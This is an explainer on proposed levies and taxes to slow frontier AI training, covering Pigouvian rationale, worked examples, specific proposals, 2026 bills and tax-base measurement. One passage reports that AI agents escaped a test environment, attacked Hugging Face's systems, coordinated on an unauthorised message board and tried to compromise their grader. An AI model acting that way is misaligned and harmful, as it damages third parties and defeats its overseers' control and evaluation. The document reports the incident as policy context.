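# Taxes and levies to limit spending on frontier AI training

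## What a levy on frontier AI training is

A training levy is a compulsory charge on the money or computing power that a company uses to develop the most capable AI models. Its main purpose is to slow that development by making each further step more expensive. Proposals usually exempt spending below a set amount, to spare small developers, and raise the rate as spending grows. The levy resembles the luxury taxes in some sports leagues, which charge teams whose payrolls exceed a set level. It would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

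### Training, research and serving customers

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model in this way or improves an existing one. Developers measure a run's size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the total for one model is called its training compute.

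A training run begins with pre-training, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this stage as the most expensive and time-consuming. In post-training, the developer adapts the model to particular uses.

Before the final training run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, abandon runs that go wrong and repeat others with changes. Research compute means the computing used for all of this and for the final run. The same kinds of chips also run finished models for customers. Each question typed into a chatbot requires a new computation, which is tiny compared with a training run, but customers ask a great many questions.

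A levy on large training runs alone would leave smaller-scale research untaxed, and that research could make up for some of the slowdown. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, but continued smaller-scale research. UA.News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this research would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

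### What frontier training costs

The clearest public figures come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus with the US market regulator in October 2026 before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, when the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet subtracts that $2.38 billion and up to $640 million more, its own estimate for free access to Claude, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's internal use of its models combined. Training alone may have cost much less.

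Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That was three times the amount for 2024 and more than half of its operating expenses. The cost of training a single model cannot be calculated from these figures, because Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

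Long contracts for space in data centres, the buildings that house the chips, lie behind the yearly bill. Anthropic blacked out the total in its prospectus, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives two outside figures. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential draft, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, which includes potential spending as well as firm commitments. The two figures are calculated on different bases, and neither is the cost of building a data centre. Both cover serving customers as well as training.

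Under these contracts, a developer owes rent on its chips whether or not it uses them, so a training run costs it little extra cash. The developer does give up the income those chips would have earned from customers, and Anthropic says customer demand exceeds the compute it has. A levy on training would add a cash cost to each run, and the developer would presumably move some chips from training to serving paying customers rather than leave them idle.

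### Putting a price on harm to others

The economic case for such a levy begins with harm to third parties. A factory that fills a town with smoke pays for its coal and workers but not for the damage to its neighbours' laundry and lungs, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for that damage too. Economists call this unpaid harm an externality. Arthur Pigou, the British economist who analysed the problem in 1920, proposed taxing the producer for it. An ideal Pigouvian tax on each unit of an activity equals the harm that one more unit does to others. The producer then continues only where the activity is worth more than its full cost.

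In their survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University count catastrophic risk among the externalities of frontier development. The developer keeps the gains from a more powerful model, while the risk that people lose control of it, or that someone uses it to make a biological weapon, falls on everybody, including people not yet born. Faivre and Cen also call the probability and size of that harm inherently speculative, which is a serious weakness in the Pigouvian argument. People can at least survey smoke damage, but nobody can say how much harm to expect from the next billion dollars of training, so nobody can determine the correct rate from the evidence.

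As an invented example, suppose a developer would spend $4 billion a year on training if there were no levy. The first dollar returns $3, and each later dollar returns slightly less. Once the developer has spent x billion dollars, the next dollar returns 3 − x/2 dollars, so the developer stops at $4 billion, where the return has fallen to $1. Now suppose the government sets a threshold of $1 billion and charges a levy at rate t on every dollar above it. Each dollar of training above the threshold then costs 1 + t dollars, so the developer stops where 3 − x/2 = 1 + t, which gives x = 4 − 2t. The levy collects t × (x − 1) billion dollars.

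| Rate on each dollar above $1 billion | Spending on training | Levy collected | Levy as a share of all training spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.0 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 50% | $3.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 33% |
| 75% | $2.5 billion | $1.125 billion | 45% |
| 100% | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 50% |
| 150% | $1.0 billion | $0 | 0% |

The first column is the marginal rate, the tax due on the next dollar of training, and the last is the average rate. At a marginal rate of 100 percent, the developer pays two dollars for each extra dollar of training, although its total tax is only half of what it spends. The developer decides whether to keep spending based on the marginal rate, so a levy can strongly discourage the largest runs while the total tax stays moderate. If each dollar of training did one dollar of harm to others, the Pigouvian rate would be 100 percent and the right amount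 of training would be $2 billion.

A hard cap, a legal limit that a developer cannot pay to exceed, would also hold spending to $2 billion if set at that level, but it would raise no revenue. The example leaves out rivals. A developer that fears falling behind them may value its last dollar of training at far more than the direct income it brings, and the government would then need a higher levy rate to hold its spending to $2 billion.

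### Deterring, redistributing and funding oversight

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI. The first is to correct harmful activity by putting a price on it, so that companies do less of it or find a less harmful substitute. The second is redistribution, since the people who bear AI's costs, such as residents near data centres who face higher electricity bills, seldom profit from it. The third is to fund oversight, because governments need auditors, testers and technical staff to enforce rules on AI, and annual budgets are an unsteady source of money. Faivre and Cen cite tobacco precedents for this use of revenue. American tobacco manufacturers pay fees that support their own regulation, and California directs part of a tobacco tax to prevention lessons in schools.

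The purposes of taxation, which the paper describes as compatible with one another, conflict at high rates. In the table, moving from no levy to 50 percent both reduces training and raises money. Above 75 percent, each further increase reduces training more but raises less money, and at 150 percent the developer cuts its spending to the threshold and the government collects nothing. That result is a complete success if the levy is meant to stop training above $1 billion, but a failure if it is meant to fund an oversight agency.

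The rows for 50 and 100 percent both show revenue of $1 billion. A finance ministry that cared only about money would probably choose the lower rate because it disturbs the industry less, while a government that wanted to slow development would choose the higher. Faivre and Cen likewise advise that a corrective rate should approximate the marginal harm, while a rate for redistribution or oversight should stay low enough to avoid needless distortion. Promising the proceeds to an agency or to the public also gives a legislature a political reason to keep the taxed training going. If a levy is designed to slow development, the programs it funds therefore need to be able to withstand a fall in its revenue.

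### Taxes that resemble a training levy

Several other AI taxes sound similar but would do little to slow training. A token tax, for example, falls on the use of finished models, which many customers already pay for by the token, a small unit of text, code or images. Faivre and Cen observe that it mostly misses the training that produces the models. Its effect on the pace of development is uncertain. It would reduce the future income that justifies the cost of a large training run, but it would also give developers a reason to shift chips they already rent from serving customers to training.

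A profits tax takes a share of what remains after expenses, and training is an expense. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, while spending billions on training and research. A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing from it over that period. Where the law lets a company deduct training costs at once, spending on training even reduces its tax bill. Faivre and Cen nonetheless suggest excess-profit taxes, which apply to returns above an ordinary level, to address the risks of very large models. They argue that a cutoff based on training compute is brittle and invites companies to restructure around it. They concede that profit taxes do not price any particular harm at the margin, and pricing at the margin is what matters for slowing development.

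Automation taxes, often called robot taxes, fall instead on employers who replace workers with machines. They are meant to either protect jobs or make up for lost payroll taxes. A bank that replaces clerks with software might owe one even if it has never trained an AI model.

### Why pacing became a policy question in 2026

In July 2026, employees of AI companies wrote an open letter about the pace of development. In the same month, OpenAI lost control of a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), about 1,200 agents broke out of a closed test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise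 the program grading them. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one at OpenAI could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He defined pacing as continuing to train models but taking enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day. In a follow-up on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors but not a tax.

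One argument against any slowdown is that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei himself grants; the catastrophe he warns of is a forecast. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, each year of delay will mean more deaths from those diseases. Faivre and Cen list the economic objections that higher development costs can reduce investment and productivity growth, and that foreign competitors gain whatever domestic companies lose. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Pigou's own reasoning may also count against a levy, since he held that activities that spread useful knowledge bring benefits their producers are not paid for. If training does this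 on a large enough scale, the correct policy is no levy, or a subsidy.

Some opponents of regulation also argue that companies already have enough reason to be careful. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued in a post quoted in Townhall (2026) that a damaging cyberattack would expose developers to massive liability claims, and that customers punish developers whose models behave unpredictably. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents but weaker for the risks that motivate a levy, because no court can collect damages larger than a company's assets. The arguments about lost benefits and foreign rivals are harder to answer, and both depend on how much a given levy would slow AI development and where.

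Sacks did not oppose slowing down in itself. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can simply slow down without regulation or an exemption from competition law. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence for his view, but its prospectus is evidence against it. The commentator thezvi, in the newsletter article *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but considers other pacing measures useless unless the whole industry takes part, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not pursue AI that improves AI. A levy would raise the cost of training for every developer within a government's reach at once, so no company would have to move first.

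## The proposals made so far

Few people have worked out a levy on frontier development in any detail. Two early proposals were written while GPT-4, released in March 2023, was still OpenAI's newest model, and a fuller design followed in June 2026. All three are forum or newsletter posts, and none contains a rate and a threshold ready for a legislature to enact. American politicians wrote several AI tax bills in 2026, but these would tax revenue, shares, electricity or data centres, so the amount a developer owed would depend only loosely, or not at all, on how much it trained.

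### A tax on data and parameters

Sammet and Wale, in *Data Taxation*, proposed a tax on training any sufficiently large model. They wrote it for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about catastrophic risks. They considered a flat fee on each byte of training data and rejected it. A researcher who counted the most common English words on the whole internet would owe a fortune under such a fee while building nothing dangerous. Sammet and Wale therefore multiplied the data by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model:

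Tax(P, Di, Df) = Φ(P, Df) − Φ(P, Di)

Φ(P, D) = max[f1(P) × f2(D) × γ − cap, 0]

- P is the number of parameters in the finished model.
- Di is the data, in bytes, on which the model had already trained before the present round. For a model trained from scratch it is zero.
- Df is the data on which the model has trained by the end of the round. Sammet and Wale describe it as the data of the present round alone, but the subtraction only makes sense if Df is the running total.
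- Φ is the fee that belongs to a model with P parameters and D bytes of training behind it.
- f1 and f2 are functions that set how fast the fee grows with parameters and with data. Sammet and Wale chose simple proportion, f(x) = x.
- γ is the rate, in money per byte for each parameter. It differs between text, images and other kinds of data, and the government would keep adjusting it.
- cap is a sum of money deducted from the fee. Despite its name it limits nothing: it is an exemption for small models.
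- max[…, 0] keeps the fee from falling below zero.

Sammet and Wale tested the formula on ChatGPT, which they said had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 45 terabytes of text. They assumed that the government wanted to collect $1 billion in tax on it, with no exemption. Multiplying parameters by bytes gives 7.875 × 10²⁴, so the rate γ would have to be about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. At the same rate, the developer of Cancer-Net SCa, a model that detects skin cancer in photographs, would owe 73 cents, because the model has only 800,000 parameters and was trained on 7.2 gigabytes of data.

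The billion-dollar figure depends heavily on what counts as data. Sammet and Wale used the size of GPT-3, whose training text Faivre and Cen put at about 240 billion tokens, or roughly one terabyte. At the same rate, the tax would be a little over $20 million.

Charging the difference between two fees stops a developer from avoiding the tax by training in instalments. If the large model were later trained on another 5 terabytes, Di would be 45 terabytes and Df would be 50, and the developer would owe a further $111 million. The total is the same whether the developer uses all 50 terabytes at once or in fifty batches, because the intermediate fees cancel out.

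Sammet and Wale also considered fees that rise exponentially with model size, which would leave small models almost untouched and make very large ones unaffordable. They preferred a proportional fee because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. Suppose the government charges $1 trillion for a model of the size it considers dangerous, and someone then finds a way to reach the same ability with half the parameters. A proportional fee would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, while an exponential one might shrink by a factor of a million.

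They suggested spending the revenue on a universal basic income, AI safety research or transfers to poorer countries. To enforce the tax, they wanted operators to keep logs from their chips for at least a year. They also raised the possibility of an international body to oversee the formula.

One commenter answered that global carbon taxes have never taken hold, and that a developer could simply rent hardware in a permissive country. The commenter also said that a developer could break a large model into parts and combine them afterwards. Someone who replied doubted that this would work for the most capable systems, since a model probably has to be large during training to learn complex things. If it did work, the formula would give ten models, each with a tenth of the parameters and trained on a tenth of the data, a combined tax of only a tenth of that on the single large model, even before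 applying a separate exemption to each.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with carbon because the harm from driving grows roughly in proportion to the number of motorists, while the first company to train a new generation of model adds far more risk than the companies that later match it. The commenter suggested a threshold that moves with the state of the art. For example, the developer of any new model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the leading one would pay in proportion to how far the model exceeded that threshold. But the commenter thought requiring permission from an international body would be more feasible than a tax, since perhaps fewer than five companies were in contention.

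The moving threshold makes sense if the danger comes from pushing the frontier forward. If the danger comes from what a model can do, whether or not others can do it too, a threshold that rises every year exempts increasingly dangerous models. The commenter acknowledged that the argument rests on an intuition about where the danger comes from. The formula has also become less accurate. Multiplying parameters by data gives a fair estimate of pre-training compute, but much of today's post-training has a model attempt problems, which takes a lot of compute and little new text.

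### Taxing training runs instead of use

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz arrived at the idea of a training tax while arguing against a tax on API calls, the requests that programs send to a model over the internet. Brian Slesinsky had proposed a small charge on every call to discourage people from leaving models to run in loops without supervision, much as a small tax on currency trades would discourage rapid speculation.

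Mowshowitz thought a charge on calls would tax the wrong step. It falls mostly on people who get a small, harmless benefit from each call, and it leaves training alone. It could even make matters worse, because if every call carries the same charge, customers will want each one to do as much as possible, and developers will respond by training the most powerful model they can.

Mowshowitz proposed taxing training runs, ideally at a rate that rises faster than the model's size, compute and data. If the tax grew with the square of the run's size, for example, doubling the run would quadruple the tax, and a developer that trained two half-sized models instead of one large one would pay half as much. He expected people who dodged a training tax to do so in ways "we are likely to prefer", and training two weaker models instead of one stronger one is presumably an example. He also suggested taxing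 the specialised chips, either when they are made or sold, or continuously, which would give the government a record of where they are.

Much of his case is that a tax on training is easier to enforce than a tax on use. A tax on use has to cover models on private computers, models that a company runs for itself and, in the scenarios he feared most, an AI that has escaped human control and is unlikely to pay. Large training runs are fewer and easier to find. As a last resort, officials can check whether anyone paid the tax on a model already in use. He conceded that someone must still detect and monitor the runs, and he did not specify a rate, a threshold or a particular use for the revenue. A reader commented that liability law has a better chance of reducing the risks than tax law.

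Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about enforcement. They recommend surcharges on the use of models, collected at the point of sale, and argue that governments could enforce them with existing means of tracking computing power. They add that such a tax captures value where people use AI, wherever the model runs. They disagree with Mowshowitz less than it seems, because Mowshowitz was worried about calls that nobody bills. Irwin and colleagues want to protect government revenue and living standards from automation, and taxing the calls that customers pay for is enough for that purpose.

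### A graduated tax below a cap on research compute

The most complete design came in June 2026 from Felipe Calero (felipecalerof), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* He is unsure whether slowing down is or ever will be desirable, and offers the design as something to have ready. It targets research compute, not only the final training run. Calero puts final runs at about 10 percent of research compute, but warns that this is an estimate for one company in one year, with some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese developers. If the ratio holds, a 100 percent levy on final runs alone would add only about 10 percent to a developer's bill for research compute.

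Calero proposes that the government set a yearly hard cap, measured in FLOP, on each company's research compute. A progressive tax would begin below the cap, at a threshold high enough to spare small companies, and its marginal rate would rise ever more steeply as a company approached the cap. A separate hard cap would limit the size of any single training run. A company could earn a higher yearly allowance by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it can manage faster growth in capability.

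He gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones, with stepped tax rates instead of his smooth curve. The threshold is 60 units of research compute a year, and the yearly cap is 100. The tax is 50 percent on units 61 to 80 and 150 percent on units 81 to 100. No single run may exceed 20 units, and an approved safety case raises the yearly cap to 120.

A company that uses 50 units pays no tax. One that uses 70 pays a tax equal to half the cost of ten units, or the full cost of five. At 100 units the tax equals the cost of 40 units, an average rate of 40 percent, although the rate on the last unit is 150 percent. The company cannot buy a 101st unit unless regulators approve its safety case. Calero leaves open whether the tax would also apply to the extra units allowed after approval.

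Calero intends the hard caps for risks that could arrive suddenly, such as losing control of an AI or someone using it for mass killing, and the tax for broader social harms that grow gradually and give people time to adapt. The cap on single runs keeps a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one very large model. It also guards against cheating, since a very large run is hard to disguise as something else. If a developer fears its rivals enough to pay the 150 percent tax without hesitation, the tax raises its costs, but only the cap slows it down.

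A central body or automatic triggers would adjust the limits and rates as the evidence changed. Calero prefers this to a six-month pause because chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so developers leap ahead when it ends, a problem known as overhang. A sustained slowdown gives safety researchers more time during the period when they can learn most. He says only that the revenue could pay for adaptation and for reducing risk.

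He raises several objections to the plan himself. A company could split into several entities and claim a separate allowance for each, so officials would have to add related companies together. Officials can estimate a company's research compute by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the total it owns, but the company could falsely report research as serving customers. The caps would limit the leading companies and let others catch up, which could make some risks worse. Because ideas spread between companies through published research and in other ways, limits on each company might need to be paired with a limit on the whole field.

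To address unemployment, Calero recommends a separate tax on the use of models, at rates that rise with their capability. He is less confident about this tax. Customers who found it too high could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Compute taxes and pacing plans without a levy

Others have proposed taxing computing power in general. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is critical of the idea, names as supporters of such a tax Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who considers it a sensible way to slow automation. The business news site PYMNTS reports that Yang wants the revenue from an AI tax to go directly to ordinary people. It also reports the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo's objections that a general tax on computing would slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection,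 and that heavy taxation could push AI development overseas. A levy that started only at frontier scale would spare most of those applications, but the concern about development moving overseas would apply equally.

The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* defines a compute tax more narrowly, as a charge on the computing power used to train models, and objects that it discourages the training that makes models better. People who want slower development would want that effect, so the objection needs an estimate of what the better models would be worth. ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, makes an argument of that kind in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026): automation lowers prices, people spend and invest more, and employers eventually need more workers. This may well be correct about jobs, but it does not address whether a frontier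 model could escape control.

Some researchers mention a charge on training without designing one. Faivre and Cen name frontier training compute as a possible base for a levy that funds oversight. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which is mainly about tradable permits, gives a tax on the FLOP each company uses as one example of a Pigouvian tax. The tax is meant to penalise inefficiency.

The best-known plan for domestic pacing does without a price. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, published four options on 5 August for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

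- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers;
- a minimum share of compute for outside customers, perhaps 70 percent, and another for safety research that the company publishes in full, perhaps 25 percent;
- a rule that companies may use a model to automate AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training;
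- a maximum level of risk, for instance a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors to judge it.

None of these is a tax or a fee. If both shares in the second option refer to a company's total compute, they leave 5 percent for private work on more capable models. A levy would let the company choose its own split and charge it for the compute that goes to research.

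The Institute for Progress (IFP) comes somewhat closer to proposing a levy. It suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research and giving companies that cross them incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. The incentive could be a levy or a subsidy.

### The bills and laws of 2026

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require large AI companies to make a one-time payment in their own shares to a public fund. The payment would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. Leddy writes in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the fund would distribute money directly to Americans or in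 whatever way Congress chose.

The bill uses training compute in its definition of an AI service, which covers developing, distributing or selling a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The commerce secretary would revise that amount every year. The threshold helps determine which companies the law covers, but not how much they owe, so a company already covered could double its training compute without handing over another share.

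Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a token tax, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 6 August. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) lists companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models) among those covered. They would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would fund public jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure and child care.

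On that description, a developer that trained a huge model and kept it for its own research would owe nothing on it, because it would sell no tokens and earn no revenue from it. Advocates of pacing worry most about a similar case, in which AI speeds up the building of its own successor. In a post that Leddy quotes, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, economists at the Brookings Institution, criticised AI taxes of this kind on other grounds. They argued that a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption and might still raise too little to relieve the national debt.

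Taxes on electricity fall on training as well as on serving customers, because chips draw power for both. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise (a tax on a particular good or activity) on the energy that data centres use. Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, quotes her principle, "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Warren wants to help families recover some of what they lose through higher electricity bills. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) places both an energy excise and token taxes among progressive plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom before the midterm elections. Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress, approving what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to the electricity consumption of data centres.

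Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed the only one of these electricity taxes with a published federal rate. Leddy reports that Salinas's August bill would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour, and that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for uses that include affordable housing and hazardous waste clean-up. By a rough calculation, the tax would add little to the cost of training. A run that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216 million kilowatt-hours, so the tax would be about $2.2 million. If the chips for that run cost $300 million to rent, the tax would add less than 1 percent.

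Other senators would raise the cost of data-centre buildings and equipment. A July bill from Mark Warner would stop companies from deducting the full cost of data-centre investment in the first year. Ron Wyden's draft of 6 August would do the same and add a tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts, with the revenue prioritised for people whom AI harms economically. Either measure would make computing more expensive for both training and serving customers, so developers would have no reason to move chips from one to the other. Leddy cites analysts at the Tax Foundation, who object that both plans leave foreign data centres untaxed and may drive investment abroad.

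A search for bills on "AI training" will also turn up an unrelated proposal by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler for a tax credit for employers who teach their workers to use AI (Fortune, 2026). The credit would be worth 30 percent of the cost up to $2,500 per employee a year.

No bill or law described here taxes spending on training itself. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), the widest list of alternatives, does not contain such a tax either. It was compiled for local, state and federal governments at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, and includes some options that no politician has yet proposed. Its nearest entries are taxes on computer equipment, AI chips and data. A legislator drafting a training levy could still borrow from Sanders's bill, which contains a threshold in training compute and makes an official responsible for updating it.

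## Choosing and measuring what is taxed

The tax base is the quantity that a levy taxes. A training levy could tax electricity, chips, spending, the FLOP in a single run, or all of a company's research compute. Electricity and chips are the easiest to measure from outside the company, but they are the least closely tied to training. Research compute is the most closely tied to the pace of development, but developers hold almost all the records of it.

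### Electricity and chips

Utilities already meter and bill for electricity, so taxing it requires almost no new records. Faivre and Cen point out that it is much harder to separate AI from other computing. A search engine, for example, uses electricity to produce results that indirectly become training data, and it is unclear whether that electricity counts as AI use. The meter also does not separate electricity used for training from electricity used to serve customers. The tax weakens as hardware improves, because if a new chip performs twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the tax on each operation halves.

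A yearly charge on each AI chip would tax the capacity to train, whether or not anyone used it. But the company that owns a chip often isn't the one that trains on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI computing in 2024 and rented from cloud companies instead. It also reports that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A tax on owners would reach these developers only through higher rents, and those rents would rise just as much for chips used to serve customers.

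Chip makers know what they sold, but the public does not, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates sales from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. A government could require sellers to report their sales. The United States already does this for some exports. Under a November 2026 rule described in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters can ship advanced chips to American companies in five named countries without a licence if they report the shipments monthly.

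Such reports would show who has the chips but not what the chips compute. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has no sealed log of its own activity, and that whoever controls the machine can reset or forge its counters. A tax office that wanted to know how a chip was used would have to rely on the operator's records.

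A threshold in chips would also go out of date quickly. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with three times the computing power of an H100 counts as three. Epoch AI put the world's total at more than 15 million, and estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. A government might exempt anyone with fewer than 150,000, about 1 percent of that total. After three more years of growth at that rate, 150,000 would be about 0.03 percent of the total, and the levy would cover many companies nowhere near the frontier.

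### Dollars spent on training

A tax on spending can include costs that a count of chips or FLOP leaves out, such as researchers' salaries and purchased data. Companies already keep accounts, and tax officials know how to inspect them. Outsiders see much less of a company's spending. For example, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports for its estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models.

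The accounts may also not show how much was spent on training. Anthropic, for example, has a shared pool of compute, and the rent bill does not separate training from other uses. An inspector would need a log of which jobs ran on which chips. A tax on computing requires the same log, so taxing spending instead saves less work than it appears to.

A levy on spending also treats identical training differently depending on who owns the chips. Suppose two companies each use 100 million chip-hours for the same training, and the levy is 50 percent of spending above $100 million. One company rents chips at the market price of $3 an hour. The other bought its chips. It spreads their price over a four-year working life, which comes to $1 an hour, and pays another 50 cents an hour for power, buildings and staff.

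| | Renter | Owner, four-year chip life | Owner, six-year chip life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cost per chip-hour | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.17 |
| Recorded cost of training | $300 million | $150 million | $117 million |
| Levy | $100 million | $25 million | $8 million |

The renter owes four times as much as the owner for the same computing. If the owner's accountants decide that the chips will last six years instead of four, the levy falls by another two thirds, although the training is unchanged.

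The law could instead value an owner's chip-hours at the market rent, so that both companies owed $100 million. This makes economic sense, because an owner that trains on its chips gives up the $3 an hour it could have earned by renting them out. Officials would then have to decide which rent to use. A chip rented for a month costs more per hour than one rented under a ten-year contract, and a chip that a company designs for itself may have no market price at all. A renter's invoice can also understate the chips' market value, because a cloud company that owns part of a developer could rent it chips below the market price and take more shares in return.

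Dollar thresholds become outdated for two reasons. A dollar buys more FLOP every year, so a developer can train a larger model for the same tax. Spending has also grown quickly, so a threshold that once covered only the leading developers may soon cover their smaller competitors too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

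### FLOP in a single run

The number of operations (FLOP) in a training run is the same whether the developer owns or rents the chips. Calero prefers FLOP to spending or chip-hours for roughly this reason, expecting the other measures to be easier to game and to fall unevenly on different companies. A chip-hour, for instance, represents far more computing on a new chip than on an old one.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before training and others can verify it afterwards. A tax office could therefore ask for an estimate in advance and settle the difference later, as it does with income tax.

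But according to the article, there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier tests and later improvements. The European Union's AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and the generation of artificial training data. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These differences matter mainly near the threshold when crossing it only triggers a duty to report, but under a tax they change the bill for every developer above it. If a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and as much again for post-training, counting only pre-training would leave half of the computing untaxed.

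The untaxed half has probably grown. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering a customer. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that laws based on pre-training would miss this source of progress. Caputo cited reports that the largest developers were disappointed with their latest pre-training runs and were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. That reasoning happens after training, so a count of training FLOP does not include it.

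Caputo acknowledged disagreement about whether pre-training had run into a limit. One later piece of evidence is Epoch AI's report that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, after increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier generation. A levy on training FLOP would have charged less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expects that growth in training compute could return strongly as more chips become available, so it would be a mistake to design a levy as if large runs no longer mattered.

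Better algorithms also weaken a FLOP threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that algorithmic progress improves language models as much every nine months as doubling their training compute would. If that continued for three years, or four doublings, a run just under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model that would once have needed 1.6 × 10²⁷. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more small developers above the threshold. The government would have to raise the threshold to keep exempting small developers, but lower it to keep covering models of the same ability.

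### Research compute and the one-tenth estimate

If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, as Calero estimates, a levy on them would miss most of the activity. The figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which the group repeated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, including about $500 million on the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5.

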